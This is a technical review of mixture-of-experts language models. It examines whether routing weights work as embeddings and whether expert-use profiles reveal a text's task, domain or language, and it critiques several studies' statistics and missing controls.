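| Classification | 51.04 | 49.52 | 47.84 | 45.02 |
| Clustering | 23.11 | 19.97 | 16.74 | 19.93 |
| Pair classification | 62.90 | 68.30 | 64.85 | 61.58 |
| Re-ranking | 48.72 | 37.48 | 43.55 | 43.91 |
| Semantic textual similarity | 60.52 | 59.52 | 51.71 | 54.33 |
| Summarisation | 28.87 | 29.26 | 27.74 | 29.49 |
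| Average | 45.86 | 44.01 | 42.07 | 42.38 |

On average, GloVe scores higher than the routing weights of all three models. So routing weights could reach these scores with only rough information about a text's words. They may hold more that the scores miss, because cosine similarity treats all 1,024 of OLMoE's entries alike, including the many that may be irrelevant, while a trained probe could pick out the useful ones. But the scores alone are poor evidence that routing captures meaning, especially as the hidden states of Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE score 6 and 8 points higher than GloVe under the same prompt.

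Li and Zhou stress that the combined embedding outperforms some models trained for embedding. The best trained model in their comparison is coCondenser, from 2021, with an average of 54.55. The weighted sum beats it by half a point in two models and falls short in DeepSeekMoE. On sentence similarity alone, a version of SimCSE, also from 2021, scores 79.97, while the weighted sum reaches at most 74.63. Li and Zhou acknowledge that fine-tuning a large language model can make it a much stronger embedding model, citing NV-Embed (2024), but their comparison includes no such model. Their results therefore show that routing weights can improve an embedding without training, but not that the combined embedding competes with the embedding models people would now choose.

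### Doubtful scores for DeepSeekMoE

DeepSeekMoE is the only model whose routing weights still score higher on average than the hidden state when the prompt is used, at 44.01 versus 42.30. Some of the scores averaged into these figures look wrong.

Its hidden state has an average re-ranking score of 38.13 both with and without the prompt. The scores on the three re-ranking datasets are 43.75, 45.23 and 25.79 without the prompt, and 43.75, 45.23 and 25.41 with it. The first set averages 38.26 and the second 38.13, so the average given for the condition without a prompt is actually the average with the prompt. A prompt that changes the hidden state of every text also should not leave two of the three scores identical to the second decimal place. The routing weights have identical scores on two of the three datasets as well. In the other two models, the prompt raises the hidden state's re-ranking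 score by about 12 points.

Most likely, some results obtained without the prompt ended up in the rows for results with the prompt. If DeepSeekMoE's prompted re-ranking scores were like those of the other two models, its hidden state would average about 45.5 and its routing weights about 45.1, so the routing weights would no longer be ahead.

Another odd score comes from a pair-classification dataset of tweets that link to the same article. The prompt lowers the score of DeepSeekMoE's hidden state from 49.04 to 36.72, but raises the score in the other models to over 82.

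An independent run casts further doubt on the exception. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers*, tested the same three models with Li and Zhou's code. They stored the models' weights at 4-bit precision, which may lower the scores somewhat. On the tweet dataset, DeepSeekMoE's prompted hidden state scored 72.4 and its routing weights 66.5. The prompt also raised the hidden state's score from 50.6 to 65.6 on one of the re-ranking datasets where Li and Zhou report no change. The prompted averages given below are calculated from Do, Le and Tran's scores for individual datasets.

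| Model | Prompt | Hidden state | Routing weights | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | None | 32.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | None | 36.9 | 35.0 | 42.6 |
| OLMoE | None | 29.9 | 34.3 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | PromptEOL | 44.0 | 41.6 | 48.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | PromptEOL | 45.4 | 38.5 | 47.9 |
| OLMoE | PromptEOL | 48.0 | 38.3 | 48.7 |

With the prompt, the hidden state beats the routing weights in all three models. Combining the two still helps, but only by 4.0, 2.4 and 0.7 points. These gains are close to those Li and Zhou found in Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE, and well below the 11 points they found in DeepSeekMoE.

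Do and colleagues did not reproduce the puzzling clustering gains. Their combination scores slightly below the hidden state on clustering, with and without the prompt. Their combined scores look more like those of Li and Zhou's joined vector than those of the weighted sum. On toxic comments, for instance, they stay close to the score of the routing weights. The clustering gain therefore still lacks an independent check.

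### The last token and the average token

A text has routing weights at every token, and Li and Zhou also tried averaging them across tokens. They compared the options on five similarity datasets using DeepSeekMoE. The scores match the model's results under PromptEOL.

| Embedding | Average score |
|---|---|
| Routing weights, last token | 61.18 |
| Routing weights, average over all tokens | 46.03 |
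| Hidden state, last token, last layer | 60.40 |
| Hidden state, last token, average over all layers | 55.03 |
| Hidden state, average over all tokens, last layer | 32.78 |
| Hidden state, average over all tokens and layers | 56.34 |
| Best combination | 71.75 |

(These are the averages that Li and Zhou list. The scores for the five datasets average slightly higher, at 61.5 and 46.1 for the two kinds of routing weights.)

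The last token's routing weights score 15 points higher than the average over all tokens. Two features of the test probably favour the last token. Early tokens have seen little of the text, so their routing reflects only the token itself and a few preceding words. The average also includes the template's tokens, which are the same for every text and make all the vectors more alike. Averaging over the text's own tokens, without a template, would show how much of the gap comes from the template.

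Li and Zhou conclude that the last token is best for both kinds of embedding, but hidden states averaged over all layers score higher with all tokens (56.34) than with only the last (55.03). Routing's score of 61.18 is less than a point above the last hidden state's 60.40, though Li and Zhou take it as a sign of routing's "superior ability" to capture nuance. The lead comes from two of the five datasets, and the hidden state does better on the other three. Over all eight similarity datasets, the hidden state is ahead by 0.14 points.

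Relying on one token makes the embeddings sensitive to noise. Do and colleagues inserted random runs of "AAA" into the texts to test how noise affects each embedding. Without the prompt, the routing weights' scores for sentence similarity fell from between 37.7 and 39.9 to between 0.7 and 5.1. The hidden state's scores were also low, between 0.7 and 3.7. Do and colleagues describe the routing weights as more resilient than the hidden state, but neither retained much useful information for sentence similarity.

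### Whether the two signals complement each other

Two embeddings are complementary if each contains something useful that the other lacks. Li and Zhou support their claim that their two embeddings are complementary with correlations, an error analysis, and a comparison of clusters.

For the correlations, they used the 6,216 sentence pairs in the STS12 dataset and nine prompts. One prompt was PromptEOL, and the others asked for a one-word description of features such as style, sentiment or complexity. For each prompt, they ranked the pairs by the similarity of their hidden states and again by the similarity of their routing weights. They then correlated the rankings.

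| Rankings compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Routing weights and hidden states | 0.51 |
| Hidden states under different prompts | 0.52 |
| Routing weights under different prompts | 0.63 |

The correlation of 0.51 indicates considerable overlap between the two embeddings, since unrelated rankings would have a correlation near 0. The paper nevertheless takes it as evidence that they capture "largely unrelated aspects" of the text. More importantly, hidden-state rankings from different prompts agree with each other hardly any better than they agree with routing-weight rankings. By this measure, replacing the hidden state with routing weights changes the ranking about as much as changing the prompt does.

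Combining any two partly independent measures usually helps. Suppose two measures each have a correlation of r with human ratings and a correlation of c with each other. If we put them on the same scale and add them, their sum has a correlation with the ratings of

2r / √(2 + 2c).

In the DeepSeekMoE test, r is about 0.61 for both embeddings, and c = 0.51 gives a predicted score of 0.70. The best combination scored 0.72. The prediction is rough because c is an average over nine prompts on one dataset and the formula is for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations. Still, averaging out errors accounts for most of the gain. Combining two hidden states from different prompts, with c = 0.52, would gain just as much if both prompts worked equally well. Li and Zhou do not report that test, which would show whether adding routing weights to a hidden state helps more than adding a hidden state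 from a second prompt.

The error analysis covers sentence pairs that at least one embedding ranked too far from their correct positions. Li and Zhou found that in over half of these cases, the other embedding succeeded. Two very similar embeddings that share most of their failures could give the same result, so it doesn't establish strong complementarity. For example, if each embedding fails on 20 of 100 pairs and 12 of those pairs are the same, at least one fails on 28 pairs, and exactly one fails on 16 of those, or 57%.

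The clusters overlapped only partly, with a normalised mutual information of 0.29. V-measure is a form of the same quantity, so the clustering scores give something to compare this with. Without a prompt, DeepSeekMoE's hidden states score 0.26 against the true topics of newsgroup posts, and its routing weights score 0.15. Two groupings that match the true topics this badly are unlikely to match each other well, even if they respond to the same features. (The comparison is rough, because the texts and the number of clusters may differ.)

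### Explanations for what routing adds

Li and Zhou propose that hidden states capture the formal structure of a sentence, while routing weights are better with paraphrases and synonyms. They give five sentence pairs that only the hidden state ranked correctly and five that only the routing weights did. In one of the second five, one sentence is about avoiding a catastrophe and the other is about preventing a disaster. But the hidden state's five include "the standards are scarcely comparable" and "the norms are hardly comparable", which differ by synonyms just as much. Ten selected pairs can't establish this difference. A better test would be to group all 6,216 pairs by how many words their sentences share and compare the two embeddings in each group.

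Ye and colleagues suggest in a footnote that routing strips away surface features such as language and token identity and reveals the "core semantic data". They base this on their finding that the router-visible part of a hidden state reveals less about such features than the router-blind part does. They say only that this may explain Li and Zhou's gain, and several results make the suggestion doubtful. Nuriyev and Kulp could identify most tokens from their routing traces, so routing preserves much of the surface information. An embedding of core meaning should also do well on its own at grouping texts by topic, but routing weights do worst at that task.

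A simpler explanation is that the routing vector includes all layers, while the hidden state in the main comparison comes only from the last layer. That layer may have lost some information about the text, or may hold it in a form that cosine similarity doesn't capture.

This would also explain why Li and Zhou found that scores varied less across the nine prompts with routing weights than with hidden states. The last layer's hidden state has to predict the answer to the prompt. If the prompt asks how complex a sentence is, the hidden state should encode something like "simple", so two simple sentences on unrelated subjects will have similar hidden states. Li and Zhou treat the variation across prompts as a weakness of hidden states, but it may be a weakness only of the last layer. In early and middle layers, where the model is still processing the text and the question, both routing weights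 and hidden states may change less with the prompt.

DeepSeekMoE's result on STS12 fits this explanation. The last layer's hidden state scores 51.99 and the routing weights score 61.97, but averaging the hidden state over all layers raises its score to 59.82, which closes most of the gap. But on the other four datasets, averaging lowers the hidden state's score by 7 to 10 points.

### The missing control

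Li and Zhou combined layers differently for the two signals, so those four drops do not show that the earlier hidden states are unhelpful. They concatenated the routing weights from all layers, which keeps each layer separate. They averaged the hidden states, which mixes all layers into one vector and lets any layer with unusually long vectors dominate.

A fair control would put the hidden states in the same form as the routing weights. In OLMoE, one could multiply the 2,048-number hidden state at each layer by a random matrix with 64 rows, apply softmax, and join the results from all 16 layers. This would give 1,024 numbers, as many as the routing weights, computed from the same hidden states. The only difference would be that the router's matrix is trained.

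Random matrices preserve similarities well. With 64 rows, the cosine similarity between two vectors typically changes by no more than about 0.125 before softmax. If the random version scored as well as the routing weights, the benefit would come from using all layers, not from the router's directions. A clearly higher score for the routing weights would mean that the router selects directions that matter for meaning. Joining the full hidden states of all layers, scaled to equal length, would also show how much information is lost in the reduction to 64 numbers.

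Neither Li and Zhou nor Do and colleagues report such a control, but Do and colleagues tested another way to reduce each hidden state to one number per expert. They multiply each expert weight matrix by its transpose and find the eigenvectors of the product, which are the directions along which the matrix acts independently. For each expert, they average the eigenvectors most similar to its row in the router matrix. The dot product of this average with a hidden state gives the expert's score, as in a router.

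| Model | Prompt | Routing weights | Eigenvector scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | None | 33.9 | 35.5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | None | 35.0 | 36.0 |
| OLMoE | None | 34.3 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | PromptEOL | 41.6 | 43.1 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | PromptEOL | 38.5 | 40.4 |
| OLMoE | PromptEOL | 38.3 | 39.1 |

The eigenvector scores average higher in all six comparisons, although the original models never use them to choose experts. The margin is mostly one or two points, and part of it may come from softmax, which Do and colleagues omit when defining the eigenvector scores. Even so, the router's directions do not seem to be especially good for embeddings.

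The eigenvectors are not a neutral alternative, because they come from trained weights and the router's rows help select them. They still lead to quite different choices of expert. When Do and colleagues used a blend of both kinds of score to route tokens on eight reasoning benchmarks, the selected experts had an average overlap of only 0.15 with the original router's choices. They also built a version that averages an expert's eigenvectors without using the router. This would make a cleaner comparison, but they tested it only on the reasoning benchmarks, not as an embedding.

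## Telling task and domain from expert use

The last token's routing weights do badly at grouping texts by topic, but adding up the routing records from all of a text's tokens might work better. If an expert runs slightly more often on program code than on stories, checking whether it runs on one token is almost no help in telling the two apart, but counting how often it runs over a few hundred tokens may help a good deal.

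An expert-use profile does this. If expert e runs on A(ℓ, e) of a text's n tokens at layer ℓ, and the model runs k experts per token, the expert's entry is

s(ℓ, e) = A(ℓ, e) / nk.

Each layer's entries add up to 1, and a profile from OLMoE has 1,024 of them in all.

### Four kinds of prompt

*Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Avinash, 2026) tested whether a prompt's task can be identified from these profiles. Avinash gave an instruction-tuned version of OLMoE 80 prompts, 20 each for code, mathematics, stories and factual questions, and the model generated 32 tokens for each. Avinash compared pairs of profiles by their cosine similarity at each layer, averaged over the layers. The average similarity was 0.84 for prompts from the same category and 0.62 for prompts from different categories.

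Avinash then trained a logistic regression, a probe that multiplies each profile entry by a learned weight and adds up the results. In each of five rounds, the probe trained on 64 prompts and predicted the category of the other 16, so each prompt was tested once. It classified 74 of the 80 prompts correctly (92.5%), compared with 25% for guessing. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 97%, still far above chance.

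The similarity of 0.84 is less impressive than it looks. Suppose a model picked 8 of 64 experts at random for every token. Over n tokens an expert would run n/8 times on average, with a variance of 7n/64, and two such profiles would have a similarity of about

(n/8)² / ((n/8)² + 7n/64) = n / (n + 7).

The similarity is 0.82 for 32 tokens and 0.98 for 320, so dividing by the number of activations doesn't make it independent of length, contrary to Avinash's suggestion. In the study's simulation of random, balanced routing, similarity falls between the two averages. The 0.62 is more informative because it shows that profiles from different categories are less alike than random ones, so the categories must favour different experts.

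The paper's theory contains two errors, neither of which affects the measurements. Avinash gives k/E as the expected entry when all E experts are used evenly. It should be 1/E, or 0.016 in OLMoE, since 64 entries of 8/64 would add up to 8 rather than 1. This doesn't change the cosine similarities, which don't depend on scale. Avinash also claims, in Proposition 1, that if hidden states are distributed differently in two tasks, routing must be too. This fails if the tasks differ only in the part of the hidden state that doesn't affect routing. Even when routing differs, the profile can be the same. If code alternates between the expert choices {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and stories alternate between {1, 3} and {2, 4}, every expert gets a quarter of the activations in both. Different profiles do, however, imply that the hidden states are distributed differently.

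### What the probe may be counting

Avinash points out that the probe sees only routing and never the tokens. But a weighted sum over a profile is also a sum over tokens. If w(ℓ, e) is the probe's weight for an expert, its score for a text is

Σ w(ℓ, e) · s(ℓ, e) = (1/nk) Σₜ vₜ,

where vₜ adds up the weights of all the experts that ran on token t. If routing depended on the word alone, vₜ would be a fixed number for each vocabulary entry, and the probe would simply be counting words, with some words counting towards "code" and others towards "story".

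A classifier that only counts words would probably do well on these prompts. Requests for code tend to contain words like "function" and "Python", and their answers soon turn into code. Avinash reports no such baseline, so the 92.5% doesn't show that the profile contains anything about the task beyond its vocabulary. Avinash also doesn't report a baseline from hidden states, so we can't tell how much information about the task the router loses.

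A better test would vary the task and the subject independently. It might include requests for a story about a programmer who debugs a Python function, and for a Python function that counts the characters in a story. A probe would confuse many of these requests if it had learned vocabulary instead of the task.

The signal was weakest in the early layers and strongest around layer 13 of 16, which Avinash takes as a sign that deeper layers respond to meaning. That fits the earlier evidence that the current word influences routing most in the first layers. But Muennighoff and colleagues found that OLMoE's later routing follows the next token more than the current one, and while the model is writing code, the next token is usually code. Late layers could separate the categories well for that reason alone.

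### Subjects that barely change expert use

Expert use has differed surprisingly little between subjects in much larger samples of text. *Mixtral of Experts* compares expert use at the first, middle and last layers on parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text with labelled sources. The share of tokens sent to each expert was very similar for arXiv physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, even though the arXiv papers contain LaTeX code. Only a set of mathematics exercises had a marginally different distribution.

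Xue and colleagues found similarly even shares in OpenMoE. The shares stayed even when they split the code by programming language, including rare languages such as Assembly and Blitzmax. When they split the data by task, the experts showed clearer preferences, especially for mathematics.

Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral comparison on gpt-oss-20b, with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert E and source u they computed a preference,

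p(u | E) / p(u),

which is the source's share of the expert's tokens, divided by its share of all tokens. By Bayes' rule this equals p(E | u) / p(E), so it also shows how much more often the expert runs on that source than on the Pile as a whole. An expert in gpt-oss-20b runs on 12.5% of tokens if the load is even. A preference of 1.2 for GitHub would mean that it runs on 15% of GitHub's tokens, and the largest possible preference is 8, for an expert that runs on all of them.

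Lasy and colleagues found that most of the experts' preferences for sources were close to 1 at all three layers they plotted. If each source had its own experts, most preferences would be near 0 and a few would be very high. A few experts did have strong preferences for sources such as GitHub or arXiv.

They explain this with their superposed specialisation hypothesis, which says that each expert handles a mixture of unrelated narrow topics. They suggest that this mixing helps because topics that rarely occur together interfere less when they share an expert. The Pile results fit the hypothesis, since a random assortment of narrow topics would be spread fairly evenly over the 16 sources. As Lasy and colleagues acknowledge, the results would also fit experts that respond to syntax and not to topics.

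A profile can still be easy to read, because combinations of experts narrow the possibilities, as they do for a single token. If expert 1 handles code and recipes, and expert 2 handles code and law, heavy use of both most likely means the text is code.

### The standing committee

*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the more radical claim that the same few experts dominate whatever the subject. The study sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, into nine domains such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each domain and layer, Wang, Xu and colleagues averaged the routing weights and listed the k experts with the highest averages, then compared the lists using the Jaccard index. The fourth and last columns below are calculated.

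| Model | Experts chosen per token | Average Jaccard index between domains | Experts two domains share | Gini coefficient | Gini if the same k experts shared all the weight equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.87 | 7.5 of 8 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.87 | 5.6 of 6 | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.87 | 7.4 of 8 | 0.947 | 0.938 |

The Gini coefficient here measures how unequally routing weight is distributed among experts. It is 0 if all experts receive the same weight and approaches 1 if one receives all of it. A layer that gave equal weight to 8 of its 64 experts and none to the rest would score 0.875, so most of the inequality in the values that Wang, Xu and colleagues call extreme comes from running only a few experts at a time.

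They picked a "standing committee" from the shared experts at each layer. To qualify, an expert had to be in the top k for more than 80% of the domains, and no other candidate could rank both higher and more stably. The committees had one to five members and received 14% to 71% of the routing weight.

The way they recorded routing probably explains much of the overlap. Unless they state otherwise, they used only the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same words, such as "Answer:", whatever the subject. If theirs did, they were comparing the same token in the same format, which is routed to mostly the same experts regardless of domain. An expert-use profile covers all the tokens, including subject-specific words like "enzyme" and "plaintiff", so it could differ between domains even if the last token's experts did not.

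The committee also changes when the texts do. Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web pages in ten languages, grouped by region, and list the committees for 14 layers. Only eight of the 28 members are also on the MMLU committee for the same layer. The researchers conclude that the phenomenon persists beyond MMLU. Small committees do form on both datasets, but most of their members differ, so an observer could use the membership to tell the datasets apart.

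Even within MMLU, domains share only some of their top experts. At layer 11 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, three experts are in the top six for all nine domains. The others are in the top six for seven, six, five, three, three and one of them. So about half of each domain's list varies, which could be enough to identify the domain. The method also depends on domains being distinguishable. Before looking for a committee, it checks whether routing vectors within a domain are closer to each other than to those of the nearest other domain, and keeps only domains that score well. The results cover all nine domains, so apparently all nine passed.

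Wang, Xu and colleagues also set the committee's routing weights to zero, one layer at a time. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to 12% when they did this at an early layer, 9% at a middle layer and 3% at a late layer, and the model often gave no answer. The committee clearly matters, although they acknowledge that they did not remove equally busy experts from outside it for comparison. An expert that the model uses for every domain can be very important without indicating which domain a text comes from.

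### Experts that follow a subject

OLMoE provides better evidence of domain preferences. Muennighoff and colleagues found that code from GitHub and papers from arXiv often activate the same experts in layer 7. One of these, expert 4, ranked first for 71% of occurrences of "GHz" and 56% of "pixels", which are both common in scientific papers and probably in some kinds of code. Expert 3, which was among the three most active experts for books, specialises in words for family members, which are much more common in books than in papers or code.

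They conclude that domain and vocabulary specialisation are closely linked, because each domain has its own distribution of words. Heavy use of expert 3 may therefore identify a book only because books mention brothers and daughters.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts perform narrow operations that happen to be useful mainly in one domain. An expert in OLMoE's layer 1 responds to "amine" in "glutamine" and promotes word fragments that help complete rare chemical names. Another, in layer 15, responds inside LaTeX formatting and promotes closing brackets. Frequent use of the first would suggest a chemistry text and frequent use of the second would suggest a scientific paper, even though the first helps with spelling and the second with punctuation. A third expert, in layer 4, handles legal citations and is closer to what people usually mean by a domain expert.

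In *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026), Do, Le and Tran report finding domain-specific experts in ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters. They also use these experts to steer four models towards a domain without retraining, and report better results than with fine-tuning. If the gains come from those experts, this is stronger evidence than a difference in counts, because it shows that the experts affect how well the model works in a domain.

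Routing may not show all of the specialisation. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* scores individual neurons inside the experts on each domain. Between 10% and 24% of the neurons score at least twice as high on one domain as on any other. Two domains can use the same expert equally often but rely on different neurons within it, and the expert-use profile would not then distinguish the domains.

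### How small preferences add up

A model can use its experts almost evenly and still allow accurate classification, because a probe combines many experts while a plot shows them one by one. Suppose each of OLMoE's 1,024 expert counts differs by 0.1 standard deviations between code and stories, some higher for code and some lower. Over 32 tokens, an expert with a higher count would run on about 13.1% of code tokens instead of 12.5%, or 1.05 times as often, a difference too small to notice on a plot. A probe using only that expert would tell code from stories correctly 52% of the time.

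If the counts vary independently, a probe that adds them all up with the right signs has 1,024 times the shift and only √1,024 = 32 times the standard deviation. The two categories are then

0.1 × √1,024 = 3.2

standard deviations apart. With a cut-off halfway between them, at 1.6, the probe is right about 94.5% of the time. No expert looks specialised, but the profile as a whole identifies the category of nearly every text.

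Real counts are not independent, so this is an optimistic illustration, not an estimate. The counts at one layer have a fixed total, consecutive layers respond to related features, and a text that repeats a word raises the same experts' counts each time. A correlation of just 0.01 between every pair of counts, in the direction of the shift, would reduce the separation from 3.2 to less than 1 and accuracy to 68%.

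The probe also has to learn which way each expert shifts. With m training texts per category, the simplest method takes the difference between the two categories' average profiles as the weights. For N independent counts that each shift by δ standard deviations, this gives a separation of about

√N · δ² / √(δ² + 2/m).

Avinash's probe had 16 training prompts per category. With m = 16 and a shift of δ = 0.1 standard deviations, the separation is 0.87 and accuracy is only 67%. Doubling the shift to 0.2 raises accuracy to 94%, though the share of tokens an expert runs on would still rise only from 12.5% to 13.7%. So preferences too small to stand out could in principle produce results like Avinash's, but a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would be too small.

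The shifts in Avinash's data were much larger than that. The squared distance between two profiles of equal length is proportional to one minus their similarity, so the averages of 0.84 and 0.62 imply that an expert's share typically differed between two categories by at least one percentage point (an even share is 1.6%). For example, an expert might receive 1% of the activations in code and 2% in stories. This difference is about 1.7 times the typical spread within a category. A probe with 1,024 independent signals of this strength would almost never be wrong, so the six errors suggest that the counts were strongly correlated or that a few prompts were atypical.

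Even these larger shifts might not look like specialisation in the Pile studies, because they correspond to preferences of about 0.67 and 1.33, close to 1 on a scale that can reach 8. The categories were also much narrower than the parts of the Pile. Twenty requests for code probably resemble each other more than millions of tokens from one part of the Pile do, and averaging over varied texts hides patterns found in only some of them. Running the same probe on short passages from the Pile would show how much of the difference comes from the texts and how much from the model.

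Experts can overlap heavily while the router's choice between them remains informative. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, examined three layers in each of six models. For each expert, they found the 128 directions that best describe the hidden states it receives. These directions differed between experts about as much as they varied locally within the hidden states sent to a single expert, so the experts do not divide the space into separate regions. Yet at all 18 layers, the chosen experts' directions described a token's hidden state better than those of other experts that were used equally often, which typically left 28% more of the hidden state unexplained.

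### How load balancing changes what the log reveals

The usual balancing penalty strongly discourages experts from specializing by subject when it is computed on small batches. The penalty is E · Σ fᵢPᵢ, where E is the number of experts, fᵢ is each expert's share of the tokens and Pᵢ is its average routing probability. Suppose a model has four experts, runs one per token, and sends code, law, medicine and recipes each to a different expert. If the developers compute the penalty on one document at a time, a single expert receives every token and the penalty is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4, the maximum. If they compute it on a large batch with equal amounts of all four subjects, each expert receives a quarter of the tokens, and the same routing has a penalty of 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1, which is also the value for perfectly even routing.

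*Demons in the Detail* (2025) tests this on models with 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters. Usually, each processor balances the load across experts over its own small batch, here at most four sequences for the smallest model and one or two for the larger ones. The alternative balances over the whole training batch of 512 or 1,024 sequences. Across code, mathematics and English literature, the models balanced over whole batches had more specialised experts. They also performed better. The researchers note that models balanced in the usual way show hardly any specialisation by domain and only some by token, and cite the Mixtral and OpenMoE results as examples.

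Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, varied the number of sequences more systematically. They trained 98 small models with a single mixture-of-experts layer, balancing over 1, 2, 8, 16 or 64 sequences with four different methods. They measured specialisation as the share of each expert's tokens that came from its most common domain, averaged over the experts. Balancing over more sequences let experts specialise more without leaving others idle, while the choice of method made little difference. The effect also appeared in a model 35 times larger.

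Their eight "domains" are Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, which they chose because almost any single token identifies the domain. The experiment therefore shows how balancing affects specialisation that could arise from token identity alone. Balancing may have less effect on specialisation by subject within one language, where subjects share most of their vocabulary.

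Falke and colleagues forced some models to send tokens to experts reserved for each token's domain. Even with domains this distinct, models that did so for every token had the highest prediction loss. The best models did it for about half the tokens, those a classifier could most confidently assign to a domain, and let the router choose experts for the rest, such as digits, punctuation and names. If the same is true of subjects, a good router's choices would reveal the subject for only some tokens.

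DeepSeek-V3 balances mainly over batches, by adjusting a bias on each expert, and adds a very weak penalty on each sequence, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). Its experts should therefore be freer to follow a domain than those of a model that balances every sequence strictly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares specialisation in two 16-billion-parameter models, one trained with a balancing penalty and one without. Such a comparison can mislead if the two models also balance over different amounts of text. According to Falke and colleagues, DeepSeek's developers originally presented the bias method as superior, but later work found the penalty equally good when both methods covered the same number of sequences.

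Comparing how much can be learned about subjects from two models' logs requires knowing how many sequences each balancing step covered. A model's published batch size is not enough to determine this, because many training frameworks balance only over the tokens on one processor. Lasy and colleagues note that OLMoE trained on batches of about four million tokens, but each balancing step may have covered fewer.

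### Experts with assigned tasks

Developers can also build specialisation in from the start. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) describes a model whose experts begin as separate language models for mathematics, code and Wikipedia, plus a general one. Even in this model, routing does not reliably show a text's domain. Competition problems from the MATH dataset went largely to the mathematics expert, but school-level word problems from GSM8K went more to the code and general experts. When the researchers left out load balancing, the code expert stopped receiving tokens, even on a programming test.

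Another way to choose experts by subject is to choose them once for a whole text. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) compares this with the usual method of choosing for each token, using six subject areas from MMLU. The two methods routed the texts very differently, but choosing once per text did not give every subject its own experts either. For example, questions on global facts and on management had similar routing.

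A more direct method is to train the router on task labels. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, define a task as a set of sentence templates and a table of facts to fill them with. One task might have the template "_ is in _" and pairs such as Paris and France, and another "_ is spoken widely in _" with English and Canada. They argue that a single-layer model can solve all such tasks using one expert per task. One attention head identifies the template and another identifies the subject. The router uses only the template to choose an expert, which supplies the next word or fact.

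The argument shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. It also seems to require templates that differ early. In the example, the two templates are still identical after "Paris is" and "English is", so a router that ignores the subject has no basis for choosing between experts.

Their experiments show what training does in practice. They took 50 kinds of fact from a public database, with five templates and 200 pairs of names for each, and trained small models to complete the sentences. The usual prediction loss, with or without load balancing, left each task spread over several experts. They then added a loss that penalises the router for giving a low probability to the expert assigned to the task,

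L = −(1/N) Σₓ log p(x, eₓ),

where N is the number of tokens and p(x, eₓ) is the routing probability that token x gives to its task's expert. In a model with 20 tasks and seven experts, most of each task's tokens then went to one expert.

Accuracy was about the same with all three training methods. Models that routed tasks diffusely completed the sentences about as well as models whose expert use revealed the task, so the lack of a clear task pattern in expert use does not mean that the model failed to tell the tasks apart.

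## Telling the language from expert use

Translations separate words from meaning better than task labels do, because they keep the meaning and change nearly every word. An English sentence and its Bengali translation share few tokens beyond some digits and punctuation, so their expert-use profiles should be similar if routing depends on meaning and different if it depends on words.

### Comparing translations

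In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) took sentences in English and 12 other languages from FLORES-200, a collection of sentences on many topics, each translated into many languages. They ran these through OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Phi-3.5-MoE. For each sentence and layer, they averaged the routing weights over all tokens, giving a profile of probabilities instead of activation counts.

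They compared each translation's profile q₂ with the English profile q₁ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

D = H(m) − ½[H(q₁) + H(q₂)],

where m is the average of the two profiles and H is entropy. D is 0 for identical profiles and 1 bit for profiles that have no expert in common. If both languages are equally likely, D is also the mutual information between the language and one expert drawn at random from the text's profile.

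Routing becomes more concentrated with depth, and this trend dominated their plots of D. They therefore divided D by log E − ½[H(q₁) + H(q₂)], where E is the number of experts. This divisor approximates the largest divergence possible at those entropies. But a high normalised divergence doesn't mean that the languages are easy to tell apart. If a layer's profile is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) for English and (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) for Bengali, D is 0.28 bits and the normalised value is 1. With the weaker preferences (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3), D is only 0.03 bits, but the normalised value is still 1.

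A second study, *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), provides a check because it leaves D unnormalised. It counted the selected experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B on 900 parallel samples from Belebele, a reading-comprehension test based on FLORES passages. The main analysis covers ten languages and defines similarity as 1 − D.

### Where languages converge

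Both studies found that languages use different experts in the early and late layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and more similar ones in between. The divergence from English forms a U when plotted by layer. The unnormalised measure gives the same shape, so normalisation did not create it.

The other models follow the pattern less closely. In gpt-oss-20b, the divergence is higher in the first layers than in the last. Phi-3.5-MoE sends every language to the same few experts in its first layer, which Bandarkar and colleagues could not explain, and its U shape appears only when the first two layers are excluded. In OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English, most languages show no U shape, though French and Chinese do.

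The exceptions in OLMoE help explain what affects routing in the middle layers. Chinese routing converges with English routing, although the two languages share neither a script nor much vocabulary. Bambara uses the Latin alphabet, but its routing stays far from English routing throughout. All four models are very poor at Bambara, so convergence seems to depend on the model's ability in the language rather than on the script.

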